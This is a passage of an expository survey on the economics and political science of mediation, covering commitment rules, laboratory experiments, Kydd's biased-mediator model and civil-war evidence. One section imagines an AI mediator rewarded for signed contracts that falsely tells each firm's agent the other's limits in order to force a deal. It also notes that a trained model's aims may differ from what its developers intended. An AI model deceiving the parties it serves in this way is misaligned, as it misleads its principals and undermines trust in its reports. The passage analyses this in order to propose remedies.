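This mediator needs no information of its own and no power to punish, but it must be able to commit to its rule, because the rule requires it to abandon talks that it could save. When two strong parties report to it, both would accept an equal split, since fighting would bring them only 0.35 each. A mediator that wants peace therefore has a strong reason to recommend the split instead of walking out.

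If the mediator always did so, a weak party that claimed to be strong would get 0.5 for certain against a strong rival, and its overall expected payoff would be 0.5625, compared with 0.4375 if it were honest. If all weak parties claimed to be strong, the mediator would learn nothing from the reports. It could not recommend an equal split to everyone, because strong parties would refuse. It could recommend 0.7 for one party and 0.3 for the other, but the party with the smaller share would refuse whenever it was strong, so the probability of peace would be only 1/2.

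Hörner and colleagues conclude that if mediators cannot commit to quit, mediation may work no better than direct talks. Casella and colleagues think that professional mediators can make this commitment because they have a reputation to protect. For *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2014), Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues consulted Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, who had taken part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators understand the value of a credible threat to quit when both sides persist with excessive demands. Quitting by lottery when both parties are ready to settle is quite different. A computer program could easily do this, but the parties would need a way to check that its lotteries were fair.

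### The rule in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the rule with 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, in twelve sessions of twelve. In half the sessions, each participant had a 1/2 chance of being strong in any round. In the other half the chance was 1/3, which requires a different rule. The computer drew new anonymous pairs and new strengths every round.

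Each participant played under several arrangements. In direct talks, the two parties told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points out of 100 or walked out. With the computer mediator, they sent the same messages privately to a program that followed the best rule. The researchers explained the rule and left it on a screen everyone could see. With the human mediator, another participant saw the messages and could recommend any of the same splits or walking out.

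| | Direct talks | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak parties admitting weakness, half strong | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| Peace, half strong | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| Weak parties admitting weakness, one third strong | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Peace, one third strong | 49% | 46% | 40% |

Weak participants were much more willing to admit their weakness to the computer than to their rival, as the theory predicts. But peace was about as frequent with the computer as in direct talks, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The peace rate with the computer was far below the predicted 87.5 per cent in the first set of sessions and 78 per cent in the second.

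The human mediators did worse. They announced no rule, and a new person took the role each round, so nobody could build a reputation. The researchers tried to give them a reason to walk out by awarding 60 points for a successful recommendation, 40 for walking out and 20 for a recommendation that a party refused. In the sessions where half the parties were strong, the human mediators walked out on 36 per cent of pairs who both claimed strength, compared with 50 per cent for the computer. Lack of commitment may explain part of the human mediators' poor results, but it cannot explain the computer's, because the program always followed its rule and the participants knew that it would.

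### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

Casella and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between theory and result. One is that the same rule has many equilibria, and only the best of them reaches 7/8. In another, everyone is honest but strong parties refuse every equal split. A strong party's acceptance matters only if its rival accepts too. If it expects other strong parties to refuse, only weak rivals will accept, and it would rather fight those, so it cannot gain by accepting. The probability of peace then drops to 9/16, about 56 per cent. In other equilibria many parties lie, and some of these bring almost no peace.

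The best equilibrium is also fragile. If everyone is honest, the rule leaves a strong party exactly indifferent between taking half and fighting. Suppose one weak party in ten claims to be strong. When such a party meets a strong rival, the mediator recommends an equal split half the time, compared with 3/8 of the time for an honest weak party. A strong party told to split equally is now slightly more likely to be facing a weak rival, so fighting brings it about 0.503, which is more than the half it would get by accepting. A party that cares only about its expected payoff should therefore refuse. Casella and colleagues proved that any lying, by weak or strong parties, has this effect whenever the best rule depends on hiding the rival's strength. The probability of peace then falls abruptly, not in proportion to the lying.

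Their remaining explanation is that people can lose very little by their choices and still cause a lot of conflict. Because 0.503 is barely more than 0.5, it is not surprising that honest strong participants accepted nearly two thirds of the equal splits, even though in theory they should have refused. In the sessions where half the parties were strong, 93 per cent of participants lost less than 5 per cent of their best achievable payoff when they were strong, and 64 per cent did when they were weak. If participants had chosen at random, only 11 per cent would have done that well in the weak role. They were not confused, but every refused split and false claim of strength made war more likely.

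The sessions with fewer strong parties help separate these explanations. When only a third of parties are strong, a weak party is more tempted to lie, because its rival is probably weak too. The best rule is therefore harsher. The mediator recommends an equal split to two weak parties, walks out on every strong pair, and recommends 0.7 and 0.3 to an unequal pair with probability 3/4 and otherwise walks out. Any recommendation reveals the rival's report, so the mediator hides nothing and a little lying does not upset the equilibrium. Peace still fell well short of the prediction, so the fragility of hidden information cannot be the only explanation. Many strong participants did not report their strength and then refused what the mediator recommended. They lost nothing by doing so, because a strong party gets 0.7 from a weak one in peace or in war. Casella and colleagues suggest that these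 participants may have preferred to start a conflict themselves rather than have the computer do it.

A designer could accept a lower theoretical probability of peace in exchange for a rule with more margin for error. Suppose half the parties are strong, and the mediator recommends 0.7 and 0.3 to four in five unequal pairs, recommends an equal split to the fifth, and withdraws from 70 per cent of strong pairs. An honest weak party would expect 0.42 and a lying one 0.405. A strong party would expect only 0.49 from refusing an equal split, and it would still do best to accept if up to a quarter of weak parties lied. With full honesty, the probability of peace would be 0.825, which is lower than 0.875 but still better than without confidentiality. Casella and colleagues recommend testing rules with this kind of margin. The margin in this example might still be too small, because the computer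 in their experiment ended up treating about 38 per cent of weak parties as strong.

Private advice has done better in a simpler setting. Casella and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim in which only one party had private information and the mediator deliberately garbled its messages. Mediation made that party more truthful and raised payoffs moderately, though by less than was theoretically possible. Both experiments support the idea that people confide more in a discreet mediator. Whether this leads to better outcomes seems to depend on how much the rule requires of the parties afterwards.

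### When the hidden fact is a party's own cost

The mediator in the worked example succeeds by influencing what a strong party believes about its rival. That helps only if the belief affects whether the party will accept a settlement. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) studies disputes where it does not, because each side knows the odds of winning but not how much the other side would suffer from a war.

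In a version of their example, country 1 proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 and suffer damage of 0.1. Country 2 would suffer damage of either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 2 therefore expects either 0.5 or 0.1 from fighting. Country 1 can keep 0.5 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.9, which country 2 will accept only if its damage from war would be 0.5. Demanding 0.9 brings country 1 an average of 0.6, so it does that and accepts a 50% chance of war.

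If country 2's cost is low, it would like to say so and get a better proposal. But if country 1 believed this claim, a high-cost country 2 would say the same and get 0.5 instead of 0.1. A mediator has the same problem. If its messages lead country 1 to make a more generous proposal, a high-cost country 2 will tell the mediator whatever produces those messages. If the messages don't lead to a more generous proposal, country 2 has no reason to lie, but country 1 learns nothing useful and still demands 0.9.

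Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds for a large class of bargaining procedures. Mediation and direct talks can produce exactly the same equilibrium outcomes if the private information concerns each party's own cost of war, either party can always choose to fight, and the mediator knows only what the parties tell it. This is true whether the mediator is neutral or favours one side, and however often it meets the parties, together or separately. To make a difference, the mediator needs a source of information besides the parties, and it must get them to believe what it passes on.

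The proof shows how two parties can do without the mediator. Each announces its private information, and they choose among the mediator's possible recommendations using the kind of joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues built for two commitment devices. If either departs from the result, both reject the settlement and fight. Announcing the information openly does no harm, because whether a party prefers a given settlement to war depends only on its own cost. This method fails in the model with strong and weak parties, because a strong party that hears its rival admit to being weak will no longer accept half.

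Fey and Ramsay's theorem concerns rivals with directly opposed interests in how to divide a prize. They note that mediated messages can still achieve more than direct talks when the parties have something to coordinate on, as in correlated equilibrium.

Whether an AI mediator might be useful depends partly on the kind of information the agents hold privately. A purchasing agent's highest price is like a cost of war, because it determines what the agent can accept regardless of the supplier's costs. Fey and Ramsay cite a similar result for sealed-bid trading between one buyer and one seller, so a mediator that only listens and advises is unlikely to help much with the two agents that missed a joint gain of 40. An AI laboratory's hidden progress is more like military strength. A laboratory's expected gain from racing depends on its rival's progress, so a mediator that learned both positions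 and revealed neither could change what each would accept.

### How expected mediation affects arming

The model so far has treated the chance that a party is strong as fixed. In practice, parties choose whether to arm, and they may choose differently if they expect someone to help them settle. Meirowitz and colleagues added a stage in which each party secretly decides whether to pay to arm before the dispute. The risk of war discourages arming, so anything that reduces that risk may encourage arming.

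The table applies their formulas to the numbers in the worked example, again assuming that half of all parties are strong. It shows the probability of peace, and how much more a strong party expects to get than a weak one before subtracting the cost of arming.

| | Peace | Gain from being strong |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining without talks | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Direct talks | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Confidential mediator | 0.875 | 0.0875 |

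Direct talks make peace more likely for a given number of strong parties, but they also make strength more valuable, because two strong parties now have some chance of avoiding war with each other and a strong party still gets 0.7 against a weak one. Suppose arming costs 0.125. Without talks, it is an equilibrium for each party to arm with probability 1/2. With direct talks, arming brings 0.14, which is more than it costs, so both parties want to arm. But if both were sure to be armed, they would settle for equal shares, and neither would have a reason to arm. No level of arming is therefore consistent with the most peaceful use of the talks. Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that the parties may end up in an equilibrium in which both arm and then fight.

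The confidential mediator avoids this. To keep weak parties honest, its rule has to limit what they could gain by pretending to be strong, which also limits what they could gain by becoming strong. When arming costs 0.125, each party arms with a probability below 1/2. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that a mediator that aims only to settle the current dispute does as well as one that also aims to discourage arming, as long as neither mediator has outside information or money to offer.

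As evidence, they compare the sizes of government armies in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. The armies averaged about 274,000 troops where the sides negotiated directly and 124,000 where there was a mediator. The comparison fits the theory but supports it only weakly, since governments with large armies may be less willing to accept a mediator.

The laboratory results are a more serious difficulty. The advantage over direct talks in the table comes from hiding the rival's strength, and Casella and colleagues point out that this feature proved very fragile in their experiment. Other kinds of outside help may not discourage arming either. In *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022) found that most interventions leave the expected loss from war unchanged once the parties have adjusted, and mainly affect who gets better peace terms.

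## Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

When each side in a dispute hides only its own cost of war, Fey and Ramsay's theorem implies that a mediator can help only if it learns something from a source other than the parties. A state may have spies or old contacts on one side, and an AI mediator might read a laboratory's computing records. The mediator must then get a party to believe its report. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a neutral mediator often cannot do this.

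The mediator that Hörner and colleagues designed follows a fixed rule, even when the rule requires it to abandon talks it could save. Kydd objects that a state that wanted to prevent conflict would not behave like such an automaton. The mediator in his own model has preferences and no binding rule, so it tells the truth only when doing so serves its aims.

### The order of moves

Two countries dispute a prize worth 1. Country 1 holds 0.6 of it and country 2 holds 0.4. Country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 and suffer damage of 0.3, so it expects only 0.1 from fighting. Country 2 expects 0.6 minus its own damage, which only it knows and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Country 2 is "resolved" if its damage would be below 0.2, because it would then rather fight than live with the present division, and "weak" if its damage would be above 0.2. The two types are equally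 likely.

The game has three steps:

1. The mediator receives a signal that country 2 is weak or resolved. The signal is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and neither country sees it.
2. The mediator tells country 1 that country 2 is weak or that it is resolved.
3. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or fights.

Economists call the mediator's message cheap talk because the mediator loses nothing by sending it, and it affects the outcome only if it changes what the listener believes.

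Country 1 could be sure of peace by demanding only 0.4, since that leaves country 2 with 0.6, the most it could expect from a war. If country 1 demands 0.6, every resolved opponent will fight. If country 1 thinks its opponent is resolved with probability r, its best demand between these two is 0.25 + 0.1/r. With no information, r is 0.5, so country 1 demands 0.45 and runs a 12.5 per cent risk of war.

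### Why a mediator that wants only peace will lie

Suppose country 1 believes the mediator. If it hears "weak", it lowers r to 0.4 and demands 0.50. If it hears "resolved", it raises r to 0.6 and demands about 0.42. The table shows the risk of war for each combination of message and signal.

| Message | Country 1's demand | Risk of war if the signal was "weak" | Risk of war if the signal was "resolved" |
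|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| "Resolved" | 0.42 | 3% | 5% |

War is less likely if the mediator says "resolved", whatever signal it received. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always say it. Country 1 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the message. Even when the signal really was "resolved", it demands 0.45, as it would without a mediator.

In a longer draft of the paper, Kydd (2002) conjectured that the same would happen in more complicated negotiations about resolve. A mediator that cares only about peace will send whichever available message would make war least likely if the parties believed it.

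A neutral mediator loses its credibility because it wants peace, not because it has no interest in the prize. Kydd points out that a stranger asked for the time has no reason to mislead anyone. Likewise, a mediator that cared about neither how the prize was divided nor whether there was a war would have no reason to lie.

### How much bias honesty requires

In Kydd's model, the mediator's payoff is β times country 1's share of the prize, minus 0.3 if there is a war. The number β measures the mediator's bias. It is 0 for a neutral mediator, positive for one that favours country 1, and negative for one that favours country 2. A mediator with a β of 1 has the same interests as country 1, which also loses 0.3 if there is a war.

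The mediator must be willing to be honest after either signal, and each signal gives a condition on β.

Suppose the signal is "weak". If the mediator reports it truthfully, country 1 demands 0.50 and gets it with probability 0.8. Otherwise there is a war, from which country 1's expected share is 0.4. Its share therefore averages 0.48, and the mediator's expected loss from war is 0.2 times 0.3, or 0.06. If the mediator lies, country 1's share averages 0.416 and the expected loss from war is 0.01. Honesty raises country 1's average share by 0.064 but also raises the mediator's expected loss from war by 0.05, so it is worthwhile for the mediator only if β is at least 0.78.

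If the signal is "resolved", an honest report gives country 1 an average share of 0.416 and the mediator an expected loss from war of 0.015. Lying would raise the share to 0.47 and the expected loss to 0.09. Because the lie adds 0.054 to the share and 0.075 to the expected loss, it is worthwhile for the mediator only if β is more than 1.38.

The mediator is therefore credible only if its bias towards country 1 is between about 0.78 and 1.38. A less biased mediator exaggerates country 2's resolve in order to keep the peace. A more biased one cares so much about country 1's share that it encourages demands country 1 itself would find too risky.

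When both messages lead to demands between 0.4 and 0.6, as they do here, the two conditions for honesty require β to lie between m/(c + g) and m/(c − g), where c is country 1's cost of war, m is the mediator's, and g is the gap between the two demands (0.083 in this example). This means that m/β, which measures how much the mediator minds war relative to country 1's share, must be within g of c. If the signal is less accurate, the two demands are closer together, so the mediator's priorities must match country 1's more closely. A mediator that suffers less from war needs less bias. If m were only 0.1, the mediator would be honest with a β between 0.26 and 0.46.

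Even a mediator with the right bias may not be believed. If country 1 expects the mediator's messages to be meaningless, it ignores them, and the mediator then has no reason to make them informative.

### Haig and Chernomyrdin

Kydd illustrates the argument with two attempts to persuade one side that the other would fight. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would go to war if there was no settlement. According to Haig's memoirs, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig would have had reason to give it even if it had been false. He wrote that his sympathy was with the British, although he tried to act impartially. In Kydd's model, a mediator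 that favours country 2 has two reasons to say that country 2 is willing to fight, because a concession by country 1 makes peace more likely and also gives country 2 more.

In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. A Russian source later said that Russia had told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side and would not have urged a concession it thought unnecessary.

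The second case is disputed. Kydd notes Andrew Stigler's argument that Russia's aims no longer matched Milosevic's and that the threat of invasion was unimportant. Weeks of bombardment had also given Milosevic reasons to settle, whatever the Russians told him. The cases illustrate how the mechanism might work, but they differ in too many ways to show that bias explains their different outcomes.

Suitable mediators are rare because a useful one must know a lot about one side and still prefer the other. Haig, for example, knew that Britain would fight partly because he had worked with British officials for a long time, but Kydd thinks that the same history made him sympathetic to them.

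### Accepting a mediator that favours the other side

Country 1 has nothing to lose by listening to a mediator that shares its interests. Country 2's reason to accept such a mediator is less obvious, but if it is resolved, it may welcome the mediator as a way to make its threat believable. Kydd says that NATO sought out a mediator biased against it for this reason.

A weak country 2 has more to fear. Without a mediator, country 1 would demand 0.45 and leave it 0.55. With an honest mediator, it gets 0.5 when the signal is right and about 0.58 when the signal is wrong, an average of 0.53. It would prefer no mediator, but if only weak countries refused one, country 1 would treat a refusal as proof of weakness and demand 0.6, leaving country 2 with 0.4. A weak country 2 is therefore better off accepting.

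This depends on what people take a refusal of mediation to mean. If country 1 saw refusal as a sign of strength, it would demand only 0.4, and every type of country 2 would refuse. Kydd argues that a social norm could determine how refusal is interpreted, and that a norm of treating it as a sign of weakness would be worth promoting when mediation makes war less likely.

### When honest mediation raises the risk of war

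Mediation does not always make war less likely. If country 1 believes a mediator's advice to show restraint, it will also believe the mediator's reports that country 2 is weak, and will then demand more. The net effect depends on what country 1 would have done without the mediator. The table applies Kydd's formulas to three cases that differ only in country 2's highest possible cost of war.

| Country 2's highest possible cost | Chance that it is resolved | Risk of war without a mediator | Risk of war with an honest mediator |
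|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 29% | 21% |

In the first case, country 1 is cautious enough to ensure peace on its own, and a mediator that reports weakness tempts it to take a risk. In the last case, it would insist on keeping 0.6, but a report of resolve leads it to demand less. In the middle case, which is the worked example, the two effects cancel out. Country 1's average payoff rises slightly, from 0.406 to 0.410, but war is exactly as likely as with a neutral mediator that nobody believed.

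Kydd expects real mediation to resemble the last case more often than the first, because disputes attract mediators when one side refuses to make concessions. This claim about which disputes get mediators is plausible, but the model does not prove it.

### Penalties for lying

A neutral mediator might be honest if it could be penalized later for lying. In the worked example, a mediator that receives the "weak" signal gains 0.05 by lying, because the lie cuts the risk of war by one sixth and the mediator loses 0.3 if war occurs. An expected penalty above 0.05 would therefore keep it honest. If the parties caught only one lie in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 0.5, which is greater than the mediator's loss from war.

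Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on this idea by arguing that deception is riskier for democratic states when they mediate, because their media are more likely to expose it.

Kydd doubted that the parties could catch such lies reliably. If the mediator says country 2 is resolved, country 1 makes a modest demand and country 2 accepts it, nobody finds out whether country 2 would have fought over a larger demand, so a lie would go undetected.

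### Impartial mediators with a preferred outcome

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, used a model similar to Kydd's but concluded nearly the opposite, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define impartiality. Kydd's neutral mediator does not care how the parties divide the prize, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers a division between the two settlements under consideration.

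Such a preference can give a mediator reason to be honest. Suppose the possible settlements give country 1 either 0.4 or 0.6. A resolved country 2 accepts only the settlement that gives country 1 0.4, while a weak one accepts either. The mediator would most like country 1 to get 0.55, and dislikes any other outcome in proportion to its distance from 0.55. If the mediator knows that country 2 is weak, it wants country 1 to demand 0.6, which is closer to 0.55 than 0.4 is. If it knows that country 2 is resolved, it wants country 1 to settle for 0.4, because demanding 0.6 would lead to a war that gives one side everything, an outcome further from 0.55. The mediator therefore reports truthfully in both cases.

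By Kydd's definition, this mediator is biased towards country 1 because it prefers 0.6 to 0.4, as country 1 does, so the two results are more compatible than they look. A position in the middle does not always make a mediator honest. In this simplified version, a mediator that preferred 0.45 would say country 2 is resolved even when it is weak, because 0.4 is closer to its ideal than 0.6.

Rauchhaus also assumes that the mediator does not bear the parties' costs of fighting, which makes biased mediators less reliable. In Kydd's model, a mediator that favoured country 1 and lost nothing from war would always report that the other side was weak, because a larger demand would raise country 1's expected share. Rauchhaus acknowledges that this "provocateur effect", as he calls it, would shrink and eventually disappear as the mediator's own cost of war rose.

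### Parties that simply disagree

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam were more pessimistic about whether mediators can inform the parties at all. Their 2003 model treats war as a series of battles over territory. In Kydd's model, countries with the same information would agree about the odds. But according to Salamanca's *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), each side in Smith and Stam's model has its own view of who will win the next battle and thinks the other side's view is wrong. A mediator therefore achieves little by telling one side how confident the other is.

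Smith and Stam found that neither a mediator that favours one side nor one that wants only peace is credible when it describes the parties' power. But Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, points out that the partisan mediators in their model do not care about the losses war causes. Smith and Stam did not consider a mediator that both favours one side and wants to avoid war, which is the kind Kydd's model requires.

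### Vouching for both sides

A mediator may need to reassure the parties about each other's intentions instead of warning one about the other's resolve. The two laboratories need this reassurance because neither can tell whether its rival would match a slowdown or exploit it. Kydd studied a mediator that has some evidence about each party's past conduct and privately tells each whether the other is trustworthy, and he found that bias makes such a mediator less credible.

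In a simplified case, everyone knows that laboratory A will slow down if it expects laboratory B to do the same. The mediator has evidence about B and announces whether B can be trusted. If it vouches for B, A slows down, and B either slows down too or exploits A by racing. If it warns against B, both race. Suppose the mediator values joint slowing at 1 and joint racing at 0. If it also values B exploiting A at 0, it loses nothing by vouching for B, so it always does, and A learns nothing. The same is true if it favours B. But if it values B exploiting A at −2, it vouches for B only when the chance that B will race is below one third. With the assurance-game payoffs used earlier, A does best to slow down whenever that chance is below one half, so A can rely on the mediator's word.

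To reassure both parties, a mediator must dislike seeing either one exploited more than it dislikes a failure to cooperate. A mediator that favours party A could still be honest with A about party B, but not with B about A. In the published version, Kydd (2006) concludes that a mediator with no commitment to honesty can build trust in a single encounter only if it cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and is not too averse to conflict. Kydd observes that George Mitchell, who mediated in Northern Ireland, assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Taken literally, that assurance would have made him less credible, because a mediator with no view on the terms would vouch for anyone.

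Reputation works better here than it does for claims about resolve, because a betrayal is visible. Kydd considers mediators that lose all future work if a party they vouched for defects. That threat can keep an indifferent or mildly biased mediator honest, but not one that would rather its favourite exploit the other side than cooperate. The threat also works only if the mediator cares about future work. Kydd notes that when President Clinton mediated between Israel and the Palestinians in 2000, success would have been a tremendous reward, and he could not be sure of another opportunity on that scale.

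### Biased mediators bound to a rule

Salamanca questions where the mediator's information comes from. Talking to the British government probably convinced Haig that Britain would fight, but that government had every reason to sound determined. In Salamanca's model, the mediator knows only what an informed party tells it in private. It then makes a recommendation to an uninformed party, which decides what to do. The mediator is bound to a rule that both parties know, so its honesty is not in doubt. Calling it biased means only that the rule was chosen to benefit one of the parties.

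One of his numerical examples could describe a regulator deciding how many months to halt a laboratory's training run. The laboratory knows whether the model is safe or dangerous, and the regulator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is safe. If it is safe, the laboratory wants no halt and the regulator wants one month. If it is dangerous, the laboratory wants two months and the regulator wants eleven. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual halt and the one it wants. With no further information, the regulator orders two months.

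The best rule for the regulator recommends three months if the laboratory reports danger. If the laboratory reports that the model is safe, the rule recommends one month with probability 5/9 and three months otherwise. A laboratory with a dangerous model has no reason to lie, because one month and three months are equally far from the two months it wants. When the regulator hears "three months", the chance of danger is only 20 per cent, so three months is also the regulator's best choice. The rule reduces the regulator's expected loss from 9 to 8.

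Under this rule, the laboratory's loss rises from 4 to about 4.6 if its model is safe and from 0 to 1 if its model is dangerous. A mediator that served the laboratory would therefore tell the regulator nothing. In Salamanca's model, this happens when the parties' interests diverge much more in one situation than in the other. When they diverge less, the best rule is the same whichever party the mediator serves. No mediator can help if the party with the information is too likely to be in the situation where it would want to lie.

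This example also limits Kydd's argument about refusals. The laboratory can say that it would refuse this mediator whatever it knew about the model, and the regulator can verify this, so the regulator learns nothing from the refusal.

### An AI mediator trained to secure agreement

Suppose a company trains an AI mediator for procurement and rewards it whenever the parties sign a contract. If the training works as intended, the mediator will be neutral in Kydd's sense. It will favor neither side on price, but it will try to avoid a breakdown in the talks.

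In the earlier example of a shipment that costs 60 and is worth 100, a mediator that had seen both firms' records could falsely tell the buyer's agent that the supplier will not go below 85, and the supplier's agent that the buyer will not go above 75. If both agents believed it, the buyer's agent would be ready to pay 85 and the supplier's agent to accept 75, so they could easily reach a deal. But an agent that knew how the mediator was trained would have good reason to disregard such statements, and would disregard them even when they were true. A mediator rewarded for keeping a slowdown in place would have the same trouble convincing one laboratory that the other was complying.

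One remedy is to bind the mediator to a fixed rule, such as a program, for turning evidence into messages, so that its wish for agreement can't influence what it reports. Another is to reward the mediator for accuracy instead of agreement. If it gains nothing from a deal, even a small reward for accuracy gives it a reason to be honest. Otherwise, the penalty for a false report has to outweigh what it gains from a deal. The parties also have to know that the mediator has these priorities. A description of its training is weak evidence of this, because a model can end up with aims that its developers did not intend.

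An AI mediator has an advantage over a diplomat if it keeps a complete record of its evidence and messages. An auditor can then check the messages against the evidence, even when a peaceful outcome leaves it unclear whether a threat was real.

A designer could also give up neutrality and provide each party with its own copy of the mediator, trained to share that party's interests. Kydd concedes that the mediator in his model may look more like an adviser, and a party could believe such an adviser when it would not believe a neutral mediator. But each firm or laboratory would have to open its records to a program that works for its rival. A party with something to hide would agree to that only if refusing would make it look even weaker.

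## What the record of state mediators shows about bias and information

Theorists disagree about whether a mediator should favour one side, so political scientists have studied the wars and border disputes that states and international organisations have tried to settle. This record is hard to interpret because states that succeed as mediators often have several advantages at once.

In 1979, Britain mediated talks at Lancaster House in London that helped end a long civil war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, after earlier rounds had failed. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, 2020) attributes much of this success to what the British knew. Officials had extensive notes from the earlier talks, and Commonwealth contacts had told them how weak some leading figures in the Rhodesian government were. They knew that land reform had derailed previous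 talks, so they kept it off the agenda and arranged for foreign money, most of it American, to pay for land. Britain was also biased, since the governing Conservative Party had long felt some sympathy for Ian Smith's white-minority government, and it had power, including sanctions it could lift. Nobody can tell from this one case whether knowledge, bias or power mattered most.

### Measuring bias and information

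To compare many cases statistically, researchers first have to express each mediator's bias as a number. They cannot observe a government's preferences directly, so they infer them from its dealings with the parties. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, counts a state as biased if it has previously supported one side. Wiegand and colleagues also looked for a defence alliance between the mediator and the government. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in an early draft of *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, used trade and the similarity of two states' alliances, on the assumption that states with the same allies tend to want the same things.

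These indicators can give opposite results. When China mediated between the United States and North Korea over nuclear weapons, it traded over $300 billion a year with the United States and over $2 billion with North Korea, according to Crescenzi and colleagues. The value of trade would suggest that China was biased towards the United States, while past military support would suggest a bias towards North Korea.

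Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008), as described in Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024), also distinguishes absolute from relative bias. Absolute bias is a mediator's closeness to one party, whatever its relationship with the other, while relative bias takes both relationships into account. If one state trades 100 with country A and 90 with country B, and another trades 20 with A and nothing with B, the first has the stronger absolute bias towards A but the second has the stronger relative bias.

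Savun argued that relative bias matters more for the outcome. That fits Kydd's model, in which a mediator's bias is a preference about how to divide a prize, because a mediator equally close to both parties has no such preference, however close it is. Savun made trade a central part of a combined index of bias. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Savun found close ties made mediators more credible and more successful.

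But trade may also give a mediator information. Crescenzi and colleagues point out that states that trade a lot have more ways to learn about each other, and that a mediator risks losing business if it lies to a trading partner. A link between trade and successful mediation could therefore come from the mediator's preferences, its knowledge or its fear of being caught lying.

Wiegand and colleagues tried to measure knowledge separately. One indicator is whether the mediating state has an ambassador in the country at war or hosts a diplomatic mission from the rebels, as Qatar hosted an office of the Taliban. Others are a colonial history, a similar legal system, membership of the same regional organisation and how many times the mediator has already tried to settle the conflict. Some of these also indicate power. A former colonial ruler may know a country well, but it may also have troops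 there, lend it money or buy its exports.

### Measuring success

Most studies count a mediation as successful if the parties sign an agreement. Two attempts at peace between Israel and the Palestinians show how this measure can be misleading. In the late 1980s, Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which helped turn Israel's main supporter into a peacemaker. Norway later brought the Israelis and Palestinians together directly in the Oslo talks, which led to the creation of the Palestinian Authority. Svensson says that many people now regard Sweden's work as the more lasting achievement, even though only Norway's counts as a success by the usual measure, because Oslo did not change the underlying dynamics of the conflict.

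Researchers can judge mediation by whether the parties signed an agreement, whether the violence stopped, whether peace lasted or what the agreement contained, and the choice can favour one style of mediation over another. An essay published by E-International Relations objects that the evidence for biased mediators rests mainly on signed agreements and short periods. A powerful state can push the parties into a deal faster than a patient facilitator can help them reach one, so a researcher who studies only a short period will count more successes for the powerful state.

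### Mediators that favour the government or the rebels

Svensson's studies provide the best-known statistical evidence in favor of biased mediators. His 2007 study of civil wars between 1989 and 2003 separated mediators that had supported the government from those that had supported the rebels. Government-biased mediators made a negotiated settlement more likely, while rebel-biased mediators, as Menninga reports, had no effect.

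Svensson attributes the difference to what each side risks by signing. A government that makes peace gives rebels recognition and a share of power, and it may fear that they will use these gains to demand more or to resume the war from a stronger position. The rebels can't easily promise not to do this, but if they accept a mediator close to the government, that mediator will look after the government's interests.

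This argument differs from Kydd's. In his model, bias helps because a party believes a mediator that shares its interests. If that were the main reason bias works in civil wars, rebel-biased mediators should also have helped, by persuading rebels that the government would make no further concessions. Perhaps rebels usually knew this already, or perhaps protection mattered more than credible advice. The result supports using some biased mediators, but it doesn't show that they succeed because the parties believe them.

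The results differ when success is judged by what the agreement contains. In *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), Svensson examined 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. He reasoned that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and will rush the parties into a deal even if its terms are worse, while a biased mediator will hold out for terms that protect its own side. He found that agreements reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice.

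Mediators that favoured the rebels more often produced agreements with political power sharing and outside security guarantees than neutral mediators did. Mediators that favoured the government more often produced territorial power sharing and amnesties for the government side. A study that examines the terms of agreements could therefore find value in a rebel-biased mediator that looks useless in a study of whether the parties signed.

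Svensson treats such provisions as a sign of quality because earlier research had linked them to lasting peace, but that does not show that these particular agreements lasted. He also acknowledges that it is problematic to count amnesties as an achievement, since they make it easier for leaders to stop fighting but let human rights abusers go free.

### Bias backed by force

*Should Peacemakers Take Sides?* (Favretto 2009) uses a formal model and cases from American and British interventions in the Balkans to study mediators that are major powers and might impose a settlement by force. In the model, the warring parties do not know whether the outside power will fight for an agreement, and they judge this partly by how strongly it favours one side.

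Peace is likely when the outside power is highly biased, because both parties are sure it will use force. It is also likely when the power is unbiased, because it will look for terms that both sides find acceptable. Negotiations tend to fail when the power is moderately biased, because it favours one side but is not committed enough for its threats to be believable.

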